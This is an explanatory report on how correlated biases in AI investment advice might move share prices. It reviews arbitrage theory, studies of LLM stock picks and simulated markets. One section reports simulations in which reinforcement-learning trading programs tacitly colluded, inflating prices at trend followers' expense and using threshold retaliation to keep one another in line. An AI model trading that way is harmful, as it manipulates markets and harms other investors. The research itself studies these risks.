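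Abreu and Brunnermeier found that news can move the price by far more than its content justifies, because everyone sees it at the same time and can act together. Several events of this kind could occur with AI advice. For example, if a widely read test showed that a popular model overrates certain companies, arbitrageurs would learn about the bias, and each would know that the others had learned about it too.

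An update could have an even stronger effect. If a developer announced that a new version would remove the bias on June 1, no arbitrageur would want to own the overpriced share on May 31. Since they would all expect this, none would want to own it on May 30 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day back to the announcement. In practice, developers don't say how a new version will value particular companies, and they may not know. Traders can test it only after its release, but they can all start on the same date.

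### Buying ahead of the crowd

In the cases so far, informed traders have at worst stayed out of a mispriced market or profited while the mispricing lasted. They can also start the mispricing. In a second 1990 paper, in the *Journal of Finance*, De Long and colleagues modelled trend followers, who buy after a price has risen and sell after it has fallen. Informed traders who expect them can profit by buying first.

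A simplified version has a share at $100 and good news that makes it worth $110. Informed traders learn the news at date 1, other investors learn it at date 2, and the price settles at $110 at date 3. At date 2, trend followers buy β shares for every dollar that the price rose by date 1. All the other investors sell α shares for every dollar by which the price exceeds $110. For buying to equal selling,

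β(p1 − 100) = α(p2 − 110)

Without informed traders, the price stays at $100 at date 1, so there is no trend to follow. At date 2 everyone hears the news and the price rises to $110. With informed traders, the prices at dates 1 and 2 must be equal, because these traders foresee the date 2 price and compete to buy at date 1 until there is no gain left from holding to date 2. If β is half of α, both prices are $120. The informed traders have turned a correct response to good news into a $10 overpricing. They profit by selling short to the trend followers at $120, and the trend followers lose when the price drops.

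How far this applies to AI advice depends on what leads a model to recommend a share. If a chatbot always recommends the same company, buying ahead of its users doesn't make them buy more. But a chatbot that searches the web may find that a share has risen 20%, read enthusiastic coverage and recommend it. Its users then follow trends without intending to, which gives informed traders a reason to create them.

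Those informed traders may themselves be AI systems. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, models a market with trend followers, constrained arbitrageurs and a few large informed speculators. The speculators can profit if they all buy, let the trend followers push the price further, and then sell gradually. This is hard to sustain because each speculator wants to sell before the others once a large bubble exists, and if no large bubble has formed, the others have little means of punishing a speculator who abandons the plan.

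To see whether software would find a way around these problems, the researchers simulated the market with reinforcement-learning programs, not chatbots, in the speculators' place. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) explains that each program in the basic version keeps a table of the expected profit from every possible action in every situation. It tries actions and updates the table based on what they earn. A more advanced version also plans by predicting how an action today will change the situation it faces later.

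When trend following was strong, the planning programs learned to inflate a price after a genuine rise in value and then bring it back down, at the trend followers' expense. They were not told to cooperate and could not communicate. Each monitored the price and changed its trading when the price crossed certain thresholds, which helped keep the others to the same strategy.

In earlier simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), reported in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simpler programs learned to trade less aggressively on what they knew, which raised their joint profits and left prices less informative. According to Goldstein, this happened when the market had very little noise or a great deal of it, but not in between. With little noise, each program held back because it had learned that the others would retaliate. With a lot of noise, a few bad results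 early in training led the programs to avoid aggressive trading, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". If chatbot users make a market much noisier, arbitrage programs of this kind could trade less aggressively just when there is more mispricing to correct.

Goldstein considers these experiments more realistic than laboratory studies of people, since a program can't distinguish a simulation from a real market. That is a fair point about the programs, but the researchers still assumed how strongly trend followers react and how few speculators compete, and real rivals change their strategies while a program is learning. The results also may not extend to LLMs that trade. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Anand and colleagues in which programs like Goldstein's coordinated better than LLMs, whose behaviour was varied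 and hard to predict.

### How far a dollar moves the price

All these obstacles matter more if a small amount of mistaken buying moves prices a lot. Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen estimate that a dollar flowing into the US stock market raises its total value by about five dollars. In textbook models, the same dollar adds a few cents at most. Alsahli cites their work to argue that buying regardless of price has more influence than textbooks assume.

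A multiplier of five can arise when a single fund owns every share in the market and must always keep 80% of its money in shares. If the fund starts with $80 in shares and $20 in bonds and cash, and a saver adds $1 of cash, the fund tries to spend 80 cents of it on shares. Nobody else has any to sell, so the price rises until the fund's shares again make up 80% of its total. With $21 in bonds and cash, that happens when the shares are worth $84. The value of the market has risen by $4, five times the 80 cents the fund tried to spend.

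Real markets include investors who are more flexible than the fund in the example, and the dispute is about how many there are. A pension fund with a fixed target behaves much like the fund in the example, while a hedge fund that thinks shares are too expensive can sell. Companies can also issue new shares when prices are high, which should shrink the effect over time.

The multiplier is also hard to measure. Gabaix and Koijen estimate it from unusual purchases by large groups of investors, which they assume are unrelated to news about what shares are worth. If some of those groups were buying on good news, the news caused part of the price rise and the true multiplier is smaller. I would treat five as a plausible but contested figure for the whole market, and would not apply it to any chatbot recommendation.

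Estimates for single companies are typically closer to one dollar of added value for each dollar of buying. Investors who find one bank's shares expensive can buy another bank's, whereas few assets can replace the stock market as a whole. The distortion can still be larger for a single company, because the money may be much more concentrated. Suppose a million chatbot users each move $5,000 from savings accounts into shares, for a total of $5 billion. If they buy across a $60 trillion market with a multiplier of five, they add $25 billion, or 0.04%, to its value. If they all buy one company worth $100 billion with a multiplier of one, they add 5% to its value.

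If the users pay for the favourite by selling other shares, no new money enters the market, so the multiplier of five does not apply. The favourite still becomes more expensive relative to the shares they sold.

Arbitrageurs are better placed to correct the second kind of error. They can short the favourite and buy a close competitor, so a general rise or fall in the market hardly affects them. They have no such hedge when the entire market is mispriced.

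### A bias that anyone can measure

Arbitrageurs have to rely on surveys, fund discounts and past trades to gauge the mood of individual investors. A chatbot's bias is much easier to measure. Asking it about 3,000 companies 100 times each takes 300,000 queries, which would cost $3,000 at a cent apiece. The answers would show which companies the model favours, how consistently, and how much its recommendations depend on the wording of the question.

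Alsahli expects professionals who question the AI consensus to find more opportunities, especially in markets where individual investors do most of the trading. Brunnermeier is more worried about AI systems that trade. Human traders are reluctant to bet against a price move they can't explain, so they may hold back when such systems drive the price. A public chatbot's advice poses less of a problem, since a trader can measure what it recommends without understanding why.

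But an arbitrageur who measures the advice still doesn't know the size of the mispricing. A model may recommend a company because its stock really is cheap, so she needs her own estimate of its value. She must also work out how many people act on the advice and how much they spend. And users may get different answers from the ones she gets, because some apps add their own instructions or remember earlier conversations.

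Knowing the current bias does not remove noise-trader risk. In De Long and colleagues' model, informed investors know this year's misperception exactly, but next year's may be worse, so prices still deviate from value.

Arbitrage is most likely to correct the price when the bet should pay off before the model changes. If a version will remain in use for a year and the arbitrageur needs two months, the bias itself is unlikely to move against her. But the number of people who follow the model can still grow, and so can the amounts they invest.

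A predictable error also makes it easier to profit by trading in the same direction as the error. An arbitrageur who finds on Friday that a new model recommends a small company can short the shares, or she can buy them and sell to the model's users the following week. Buying on Friday pushes the price further from value, but it is the better trade if most users have yet to ask the model. Shorting is better once they have bought.

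### When arbitrageurs ask the same models

All of this assumes that the arbitrageur's own estimate is sound. But many professionals now use AI models in their research, and they may miss a mispricing if their models share the bias that caused it.

Suppose a popular chatbot values the $100 share from the earlier example at $102, and its users push the price to $102. An arbitrageur relies on a different model, whose errors are about as large as the chatbot's and have a correlation of 0.5 with them, close to what Ross and colleagues measured between LLMs. When the chatbot's estimate is $2 too high, her model's will be $1 too high on average. She thinks the share is worth $101, so she sees half of the error and stops selling when the price falls to $101. If she used the same model in the same way as the chatbot's users, she would see no error to correct.

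Adding arbitrageurs doesn't help if they all depend on that second model, because they all stop trading at $101. One good independent estimate, backed by enough money, would help more. A professional can also use an LLM without relying on its valuation, for example by having it extract figures from company accounts and then valuing the company herself.

Shared models create a further problem even when they are right. If they lead many funds to the same trades, those funds lose money at the same time when a mispricing widens. Shleifer and Vishny assume this of arbitrageurs who share a strategy, which is why investors in their model withdraw money from all of them at once. The funds that might have bought from a distressed competitor are then selling too. Brunnermeier suggests requiring a diversity of AI designs among traders, mainly to prevent collusion, and this would also help here if the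 designs made different mistakes.

The table gives the direction in which each condition should push, if the others stay the same.

| Condition | A bias should vanish if | A bias should last if |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Arbitrageurs have more money than they need to offset the users' demand | The demand exceeds their funds, and clients or lenders leave after losses |
| Short selling | The model underrates the share, or borrowing it is cheap | The model overrates a share that few owners will sell or lend |
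| Timing | Arbitrageurs learn of the bias together | They learn of it one by one, and each waits for the others |
| Users' response to price | Users buy less as the price rises | Rising prices bring more recommendations and more buying |
| Scope | It concerns one company with close competitors | It concerns a whole sector or the whole market |
| Model updates | Traders expect an early update to remove it | Updates are rare, or bring new biases that nobody can predict |
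| Arbitrageurs' estimates | Their errors are unrelated to the chatbot's | They rely on the same models as its users |

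## Tests of AI models: do they make the same investment mistakes?

When researchers ask models from different companies the same questions, the models make many of the same mistakes. The investment mistakes they make depend heavily on the question, and a model that picks a risky handful of technology shares for one user may recommend a broad index fund to another.

### Wrong in the same way

Two good models often agree because both are right, so Kim, Garg and colleagues (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025) looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they picked the same wrong answer. They took multiple-choice exam questions from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions.

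On the smaller leaderboard, each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. The models matched 60% of the time. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions had nine wrong options, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected from random choice.

Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and even students who have never met choose the same ones. Sometimes the answer key itself is wrong, so good models are marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used a stricter baseline, which allows for models' tendency to favour options in certain positions, and compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 hard science questions. All four models got six of the questions wrong, and when GPT-4.1 and a Claude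 model shared a wrong answer, both usually repeated it when asked again. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the results suggest that a user can't reliably catch an error by asking the same model twice or by asking a rival model.

Kim and colleagues also found that, on the smaller leaderboard, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions both got wrong. Their regression estimates that this share rises to about 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, whereas sharing a developer adds only 2 percentage points. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer adds 7 points and sharing an underlying architecture adds 8, more than the 5 points from the same improvement in accuracy. Goel and colleagues (2025), whom Kim and colleagues cite, also found that more capable models make more similar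 mistakes.

If that pattern holds for investment questions, better models may not bring the crowd much closer to the right price. If each user's typical error, σ, halves while the correlation, ρ, quadruples, the floor of ρσ² doesn't change, and a large crowd is as far off as before.

A third test by Kim and colleagues is closer to investing than exam questions are, because it asks for a judgement. In it, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs. The researchers rated some of the pairs by hand and treated the gap between a model's rating and their own as the model's error. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. But mistakes in the human ratings inflate this figure, because they make every model appear to err in the same direction. The problem is much worse with shares, where researchers usually judge an answer by what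 the price happened to do next.

### Three models that nearly always say Buy

That problem affects the high rate of agreement reported in *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026). The study recorded daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed companies, most of them in technology, from February 17 to November 24, 2026. On 189 occasions, all three models gave a Buy or a Sell on the same company on the same day. In calm markets, all three calls were Buys in 97.0% of these cases. The figure was 95.6% when the Nasdaq-100 index had fallen over roughly the previous month.

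Zhang counted a call as right if the share price moved in the predicted direction over about the next month, and found an average correlation of 0.96 between the models' errors. To express what this costs, Zhang converted it into a number of effective voters, meaning how many independent advisers would be as useful as the group. The conversion follows from the variance of an average. With three models,

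(1 − ρ)σ²/3 + ρσ² = σ²(1 + 2ρ)/3

The average of n independent errors has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = 3/(1 + 2ρ)

Three independent models count as three voters, and three identical ones count as one. At a correlation of ρ = 0.96, the three models count as 1.03 voters. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, almost the same as the average single model, while three independent models of the same accuracy would have reached 64.9%.

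N models with correlation ρ are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent models, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ. If the correlation is 0.5, a hundred models are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

The 0.96 mostly measures agreement. If two models rate the same share a Buy on the same day, they will both be right or both be wrong, whatever their reasons. Suppose that two models each rate a random 5% of companies Sell and all the others Buy, in a market where 60% of shares rise. Their errors have a correlation of 0.80 even though they share no information, and three such models would count as 1.15 voters. Three careful analysts who independently decided that every company on the list was worth buying would count as one.

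Zhang also reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.64. This measure discounts the agreement expected by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Even this number depends on very few cases. Among the 100 calm-market occasions with a known outcome, the models disagreed twice and agreed to sell once.

The sample also leaves out an important kind of disagreement, because Zhang doesn't count a Hold as a call. A day on which two models said Buy and the third said Hold is not among the 189. DeepSeek said Sell in 27.5% of all its calls, compared with 8.5% for Gemini and 1.8% for Claude. Yet hardly any of DeepSeek's 205 Sells appear in the three-way comparison, because at least one of the other models had usually made no call.

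It is also unclear whether saying Buy was a mistake. Shares on the list rose over the following month 53.2% of the time in calm markets and 61.9% of the time after a fall, so a model with no information about individual shares would be right most often by always saying Buy. The unanimous Buys were right 61.9% of the time in calm markets and 69.0% after a fall, somewhat more often than the shares rose in general. Zhang's manual calls, made alongside the models', were even more one-sided, with 830 Buys out of 833.

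There is still good evidence that these models rarely recommend selling a large technology company. DeepSeek became less bullish during the sell-off of October and November, when Nvidia lost 47% of its value in about six weeks, but Claude's share of Buy recommendations stayed high every month. This comparison covers only one sell-off and one investor's list of companies.

### The shares that models pick

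Researchers can't tell from a general preference for buying which shares might become too expensive, so they ask the models to build portfolios. For *AI Managed Household Portfolios* (2026), Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan began asking daily in August 2025, using two versions of ChatGPT and one each of Claude, Gemini and Grok. They collected the answers in real time, so the models couldn't use information about how the picks later performed. They asked the models either to pick shares that would beat a market index over a year or to manage an existing portfolio.

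The models recommended a few large technology companies whose shares had recently risen and were expensive relative to the accounting value of their assets. ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks research finds* (2026) reports that a ChatGPT version held about 20 assets, put 18–20% of the money into Nvidia, and became more concentrated as it managed the portfolio. Gemini held a median of 4.5 stocks, according to Altiorem's *AI managed household portfolios*, a summary of the study. On average, 40.9% of the money went to semiconductor companies. The portfolios had a beta of 1.6, so they tended to rise or fall 1.6% when the market rose or fell 1%. When the researchers asked for a beta between 0.9 and 1.1, the models kept choosing portfolios near the top of that range.

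Media attention strongly influenced the picks. The recommended companies averaged 156,800 news articles, compared with 16,500 for companies in general. They were also about 15 times as large, and large companies get more coverage, but Carlin and colleagues still found a strong link with attention in their regressions. The influence of media attention would explain why models from rival developers tend to favour the same companies, since they learn from and search much of the same material. It also means the favourite could change as news coverage changes, without any update to the model. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) tested seven older models and also found consistent favourites, including Apple shares.

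CFA Institute's *Attention Bias in AI-Driven Investing* (2026), an opinion piece, suggests that AI models, like human investors, favor stocks with heavy trading and social media chatter, and that the models are too cautious about small companies. These are plausible guesses that still need testing.

It is harder to say whether the portfolios were mistakes. A model asked to beat the index has reason to depart from it, and concentrating its picks is one way to do that. Over six months the picks beat the S&P 500 by about 1.7 percentage points, but they beat shares of similar size, valuation and recent performance by only 0.6 points, which could easily be luck. Users would therefore have taken a lot of extra risk without clear evidence that the model had any skill. Six months is also too short to tell whether the shares were overpriced.

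In *Biased echoes*, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann asked ChatGPT 3.5, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini how to invest $10,000. Each prompt was written as if from a person aged 15, 30 or 50 with a low, medium or high tolerance for risk. They sent each of the nine versions to each chatbot ten times, for 270 answers in all. The recommended portfolios had more in the United States, in single sectors and in recently popular investments than a global share fund. They also had more actively managed money and higher fees. Prompts designed to remove these biases only partly worked.

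Part of this result comes from the benchmark. A world index fund has no active management and charges 0.07% a year, so almost any other recommendation looks more active and more expensive. The prompt also asked for a table with names and ticker symbols, which makes the model more likely to list individual shares. Of the findings, the tilt towards American companies and popular sectors matters most for prices, although the models tested are several generations old.

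### Preferences that resist evidence

A bias does less harm if good evidence can overcome it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, tested whether it can, using six models and 427 companies that had been in the S&P 500 for at least five years. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the evidence, and each item described a made-up event that would raise or lower the share price by 5%. The tested model saw as many reasons to buy as to sell, in random order, and had to choose one or the other. Lee and colleagues repeated this ten times for each company.

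They measured preference as the difference between the number of Buys and Sells, ignoring the sign, divided by ten. A model that always makes the same choice scores 1. Choosing by coin toss would score about 0.25 on average rather than zero, because ten tosses rarely split evenly. Llama 4 Scout averaged between 0.75 and 0.96 in the different sectors and DeepSeek-V3 between 0.63 and 0.84, so both nearly always had a favourite answer. GPT-4.1 scored between 0.34 and 0.48, not far above the coin-toss average.

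The score has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a model leans toward buying or selling. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.86 for the largest quarter of companies and 0.67 for the smallest, but a model that firmly recommended selling every large company would get the same high score. It is safer to read the results as firmer recommendations about large companies than as the preference for them that Lee and colleagues describe. DeepSeek-V3's recommendations were firmest about technology, Qwen3's about utilities and Llama 4 Scout's about energy.

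The researchers then gave each model stronger evidence against its initial preference than for it. When they gave only contrary evidence, every model switched almost every time. When they included some supporting evidence, the models switched much less often, even though the contrary items still outnumbered the supporting ones. In another test, the two sides had equally many items, but the contrary ones predicted a price move of 15% instead of 5%. Most models still switched less than 60% of the time. The models with the strongest initial preferences generally switched least often.

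This could affect how long a shared error lasts. When a company the models favor reports bad results, some good news usually comes with them, and that may be enough for the models to keep recommending the shares. The test is somewhat artificial because it reduces each event to a percentage. Lee and colleagues note that a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers, could simply add up the numbers.

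Outside opinions are another source of shared error. *Fin-Bias* (2026) gave models long analyst reports with and without the analyst's rating, and the models' recommendations moved towards the rating when it was included. The experiments also included fake opinions. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the analyst's opinion, and different models that read the same report can make the same mistake.

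### Forecasts from past returns

Portfolio tests can't easily separate a wrong belief from a taste for risk. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, presented at the American Economic Association's 2026 meeting, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for forecasts instead. They entered it in 1,283 past contests in which people had ranked ten shares by their expected return over the coming week. They gave it each share's returns for the previous 12 weeks but no company names, so it couldn't use memorised outcomes.

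GPT-4o expected recent winners to keep winning and gave the latest weeks the most weight. In these data, short-term winners tended to fall back, so the shares it ranked near the top did worse on average. The human contestants made a similar mistake, but they reacted more strongly to losses, while GPT-4o reacted more strongly to recent gains. Telling the model to reason step by step or to avoid known biases helped only a little. Asking it to first reflect on a well-known paper about this error worked best, reducing the effect by about 30%.

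In a second test, the model forecast monthly returns for 500 randomly chosen cases from 1926 to 2023, each with ten years of data. Its forecasts averaged 2.0% a month. Past returns in the data it saw averaged 1.38%, and the returns that followed averaged 1.12%. Compounded over a year, the average forecast comes to about 27% and the average actual return to about 14%. The model was also overconfident. The ranges it gave should have contained the actual return 80% of the time but did so only 69% of the time.

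Chen and colleagues also asked several models to forecast the S&P 500 from its recent monthly returns. GPT-4o's forecasts had a correlation of 0.74 with those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.67 with those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. These may be the best available estimates of ρ for an investment question. Past monthly returns are very little help in predicting the next month's, so a good forecast would hardly change from month to month, and most of the variation in the models' forecasts is error. The comparison doesn't use the later return, so it also avoids the problem with Zhang's figure. At a correlation of 0.7, three models count as 1.25 independent voters. However, the models all received the same data and prompt, whereas real users would supply different ones.

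Findings conflict on the direction of this bias. GPT-4o extrapolates past returns, and Carlin and colleagues' models bought recent winners. But when Lee and colleagues presented one argument for following the trend and another for betting on a reversal, all six models leaned towards the reversal, four of them clearly. The most likely explanation is that the questions took different forms. A model given a column of numbers tends to continue the pattern, one asked for stock picks draws on whatever is in the news, and one shown a written debate may favour the argument that sounds more thoughtful. Two users of the same model could therefore get opposite advice about the same rising share, and their orders would partly cancel out.

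### Irrelevant context

The conversation around a question can also change a model's answer. In Zheng's (2026) *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, eight GPT models repeatedly chose between a bond that paid $3 and a stock that either paid or lost $10. A good stock paid off 75% of the time and a bad one 25%, and the model had to work out from past payoffs which kind it faced. A good stock earns $5 on average and a bad one loses $5, so the stock beats the bond on average only if the chance that it is good exceeds 80%.

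Before each choice, the model received an unrelated picture and described its associations with it. The models chose the stock 16.8 percentage points more often after cheerful pictures than after gloomy ones. But their estimates of the chance that the stock was good barely changed and stayed close to the correct figure. The pictures had less effect on the GPT-5 models.

A bias of this kind affects prices only if many users share the context. The effects of one user's holiday photo and another's parking fine should roughly cancel. Zheng points out that common interfaces, prompts and search systems could give everyone the same cue. Training could do the same. A small GPT model chose the stock 51% of the time after extra training on invented positive restaurant reviews, against 42% after negative ones. A developer could thus shift the risk appetite of millions of users with training text unrelated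 to finance.

The table lists the direction of each bias. None of the studies measured how far real users share these biases, so the last column is a judgement based on each bias's likely cause.

| Bias | Direction | Evidence | Common to many users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctance to sell | Towards Buy | Zhang | Probably, for large technology companies |
| Media attention | Towards large companies in the news | Carlin and colleagues | Yes, if models read the same news |
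| Familiar markets | Towards US shares and popular sectors | Winder and colleagues | Yes, but the tests used old models |
| Extrapolation | Towards recent winners | Chen and colleagues | Mainly among users who supply past returns |
| Contrarian arguments | Towards recent losers | Lee and colleagues | Mainly among users who supply arguments |
| Optimism | Towards high return forecasts | Chen and colleagues | Probably |
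| Stubbornness | Towards the model's first preference | Lee and colleagues | Within a model, less so between models |
| Analysts' ratings | Towards the rating in the report | *Fin-Bias* | Yes, if users rely on the same reports |
| Mood | Towards risk after cheerful context | Zheng | Only if the context is common |

### Questions about saving and questions about stocks

Two large studies had results much more favourable to AI advice. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write their own prompts about spending and investing, then sent the prompts to GPT-5.2. They turned the answers into amounts to save and invest, and simulated the lives of people who followed the advice year after year. Over 99% of the simulated people owned shares, mostly through diversified funds, and their exposure to shares declined after age 45. Individual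 stocks, gold and cryptocurrency each received only a few percent of the money. Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results.

Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, asked 32 models for portfolios to suit 64 kinds of investor. The portfolios generally suited the investor, and their past returns were about as good as those of professionally managed ones. But the researchers also found signs of home bias, an excessive preference for companies in the investor's own country. If users in different countries each favour their own market, this bias pushes their money into different markets.

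These results can be consistent with the Nvidia-heavy portfolios because the prompts differ. Someone who asks how to save for retirement gets the standard advice in personal finance books to spread the money widely. Someone who asks which shares will beat the market has ruled that answer out. Winder and colleagues' prompt falls between the two, because it mentions savings and risk but asks for names and ticker symbols. *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) found that an AI assistant on one real investment platform moved users towards index funds.

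The effect on any one company therefore depends on how much money people invest based on each kind of answer. Suppose a broad fund has 7% of its money in Nvidia and an AI-picked portfolio has 19%. If people who follow AI advice put a tenth of their money into such portfolios and the rest into the fund, 8.2% of it ends up in Nvidia, only slightly more than the fund's 7%. If they put half into AI-picked portfolios, the figure is 13%.

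Sound advice can still be correlated, and it can fail to correct a mispricing. Choukhmane and colleagues found that the models seldom told people to rebalance. Rebalancing means selling some shares after they rise and buying after they fall, which works against a mispricing. The simulated investors instead let their exposure drift upwards with the market. A more technical prompt improved other parts of the advice but didn't fix this.

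Better questions can help with stock picking as well. For *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from Spain's market regulator, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) had four AI services score the 35 companies in the country's main share index every month from April 2025 to January 2026. Without guidance, the models used outdated or invented figures and carried early mistakes through their calculations. They could beat the market when an expert corrected them along the way, and official company filings also made their forecasts more accurate. Few casual users would know enough to make such corrections. But an invented figure may differ from one conversation to the next, and errors like that largely cancel out across many users.

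### From an answer to a price

These tests don't show whether anyone trades on a model's answers. Most of them also use a fixed prompt, often in a new session with no memory of earlier conversations. Real users' prompts and conversation histories vary, so their errors are probably less correlated than the models' errors in the tests.

The tests also can't show whether a stock's price already reflects the models' recommendations. If newspapers made Nvidia popular, their readers may have bid up its shares long before a chatbot was trained on the same articles. The chatbot's recommendation might then bring in few new buyers.

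In the weekly contests, GPT-4o's rankings had a correlation of only 0.28 with the average human ranking, which gives a rough idea of how much of the models' error is new to the market. An investor who adopts the model's judgement would therefore often make a different mistake from the human crowd's. Whether this makes prices better or worse depends on how many investors switch. The first few add some variety to the crowd's errors, but that variety disappears if most investors switch to the same model.

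## Simulated markets in which AI models trade

In a simulated market, the models' answers set a price. Researchers give each model play money and shares and let it trade. They decide what the shares pay, so they know the fundamental value exactly and can measure any mispricing. But they also choose the other conditions, such as who trades, how much money the traders have and what they read, and many of the results depend on those choices.

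### Turning answers into a price

In each round, a program sends every model recent prices and that model's own cash and share holdings. The model replies with orders in a fixed format, and the program uses all the orders to set a new price. Ross and colleagues use the formula given earlier, in which the price rises when traders try to buy more shares than they try to sell. Other researchers hold an auction and pick the price at which the most shares change hands. Suppose traders would buy five shares and sell four at $15, so four would change hands. If they would buy only three at $16 and sell only two at $14, the price is set at $15.

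The fundamental value usually comes from a dividend and an interest rate. If a share pays 70 cents a round on average and cash earns 5%, the share is worth 0.70/0.05 = $14, because $14 in cash would also earn 70 cents a round.

### Do better models trade more alike?

Before running a market, Ross and colleagues gave seven LLMs 64 trading scenarios that differed in the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. They gave each model every scenario five times and averaged its orders.

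They then split each model's orders into two parts. The corrective part rises and falls with the gap between value and price, as an arbitrageur's orders would. The rest is non-corrective. If a model typically buys two shares for every dollar of underpricing, and the price is $20 too low, the corrective part is 40 shares. If the model orders 50 shares, the other 10 are non-corrective.

The more capable two models were on general benchmarks, the more closely their non-corrective orders moved together. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in wrong answers to exam questions. Capability and a shared developer together explained about half of the variation in how closely orders moved together across the 21 pairs of models, though sharing a developer made no clear difference.

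A single model's non-corrective orders had a variance of 0.021. Averaging the orders of an unlimited number of such models would reduce the variance only to 0.010, because the orders are correlated. Averaging can therefore reduce the typical deviation (the square root of the variance) by at most about 31%.

The link with capability is less certain than the statistics suggest. The 21 pairs come from seven models, each in six pairs, so they aren't independent. Several of the models are small, and a weak model's orders may be erratic, which would lower its correlation with every other model. Greater capability could also make the deviations smaller. The floor of 0.010 is a single figure for the whole group, so it doesn't show whether a group of more capable models would deviate more.

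Non-corrective orders needn't be mistakes. For example, an order placed in sensible response to an analyst's report counts as non-corrective because the gap between price and value doesn't explain it. Ross and colleagues attribute much of the common behaviour in the simulated market to the traders' identical starting portfolios, which make them run out of cash or shares at about the same time. Real investors start with different portfolios. Their orders should also be less correlated than the averages of five answers, because each investor usually acts on only one.

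### Sound information and false commentary

Ross and colleagues filled each simulation with copies of one model and a varying number of noise traders, who bought and sold at random. A market maker quoted prices to both. The share was worth $100 at first, $120 from round 33, and $90 from round 66 until the simulation ended at round 100. The models received a slightly inaccurate estimate of this value.

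When the information was sound, the price followed the value more closely as LLMs replaced noise traders. When only LLMs traded, the average gap between price and value was $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three but left the largest gap because it placed smaller orders for each dollar of mispricing. A cautious model may be a better adviser and still correct prices more slowly.

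Next, the researchers added eight pieces of market commentary to every trader's message in every round. When the commentary was generic and pointed in no consistent direction, the LLMs still kept the price closer to value than noise traders did. In the other version, all eight pieces said that the displayed estimate was 25–30% too high and told the traders to use a lower one. The average pricing error grew with the share of LLMs, and when only LLMs traded, it was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone.

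Under the generic commentary, every order pushed the price towards the share's true value. Under the false commentary, only 68% of Gemini's orders did, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's. These percentages can result from trading consistently on a false value rather than at random. If traders believe that a $100 share is worth $72.50, they sell at $80, which is a mistake, and buy at $65, which happens to be right. When the price settles near the false value, they will place both right and wrong orders.

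A fall in the price is unsurprising when every informed trader reads and believes that it should fall. The more useful finding is that all three models believed the commentary rather than the estimate they had received. But the experimenters wrote the false commentary and gave it to everyone, so the experiment doesn't show that models would develop such an error themselves or that real investors would all read the same thing. The experiment also included only three runs for each combination of model, commentary and share of LLMs, and no market mixed models from different developers.

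The experiment's most important omission is an arbitrageur, a trader who knew the true value and disbelieved the commentary. Without one, the experiment can't show whether the mispricing would persist if informed traders bet against it.

The pricing formula can be used to estimate roughly how far such traders could correct the price. If everyone trades in proportion to the gap between the price and their own estimate, buying and selling balance when the price equals the average estimate. If a fifth of traders know that the share is worth $100 and the rest think it is worth $72.50, the price settles at 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 72.50 = $78. If half know, it settles at $86.25. To bring the price within a dollar of $100, the informed traders would have to respond to the gap about 26 times as strongly as everyone else combined.

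They might not have to do so for long. The biased traders can sell only the shares they own, so a buyer with enough cash could buy all those shares and wait. Whether the error lasted would then depend on the buyer's funding and patience, which the simulation leaves out.

### Copying other traders

Hansen and Lee tested a different risk, that AI models might disregard their own information and copy other traders. They repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London, replacing the professionals with four LLMs released in 2024 and early 2025.

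In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Each trader gets a private hint, which is right 70% of the time, and can see all earlier trades. Before seeing the hint, traders say what they would do if it were good news and if it were bad news. A computer then picks which trader gets to trade and adjusts the price.

In one version, the price fully reflects each trade, so traders always do best by following their own hints. The models followed their hints in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. According to Hansen and Lee's later figures, the professionals copied the crowd in about 5% of decisions, while the models never did.

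In the other version, the price reacts too slowly to the information in earlier trades, so copying can pay. The results were as follows.

| | Professionals | AI models | AI models told when copying pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed their own hint | 50.9% | 97.4% | 18.7% |
| Copied the crowd | 6.2% | 0% | 47.4% |
| Copying would have paid | 39.5% | 36.6% | 81.5% |

The models acted independently partly because they failed to learn from other traders. In one market, traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was about 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 after a good hint and 30 after a bad one, the same values it would have given if nobody had traded. Hansen and Lee calculate that the correct values were 96 and 83, so the model should have bought either way.

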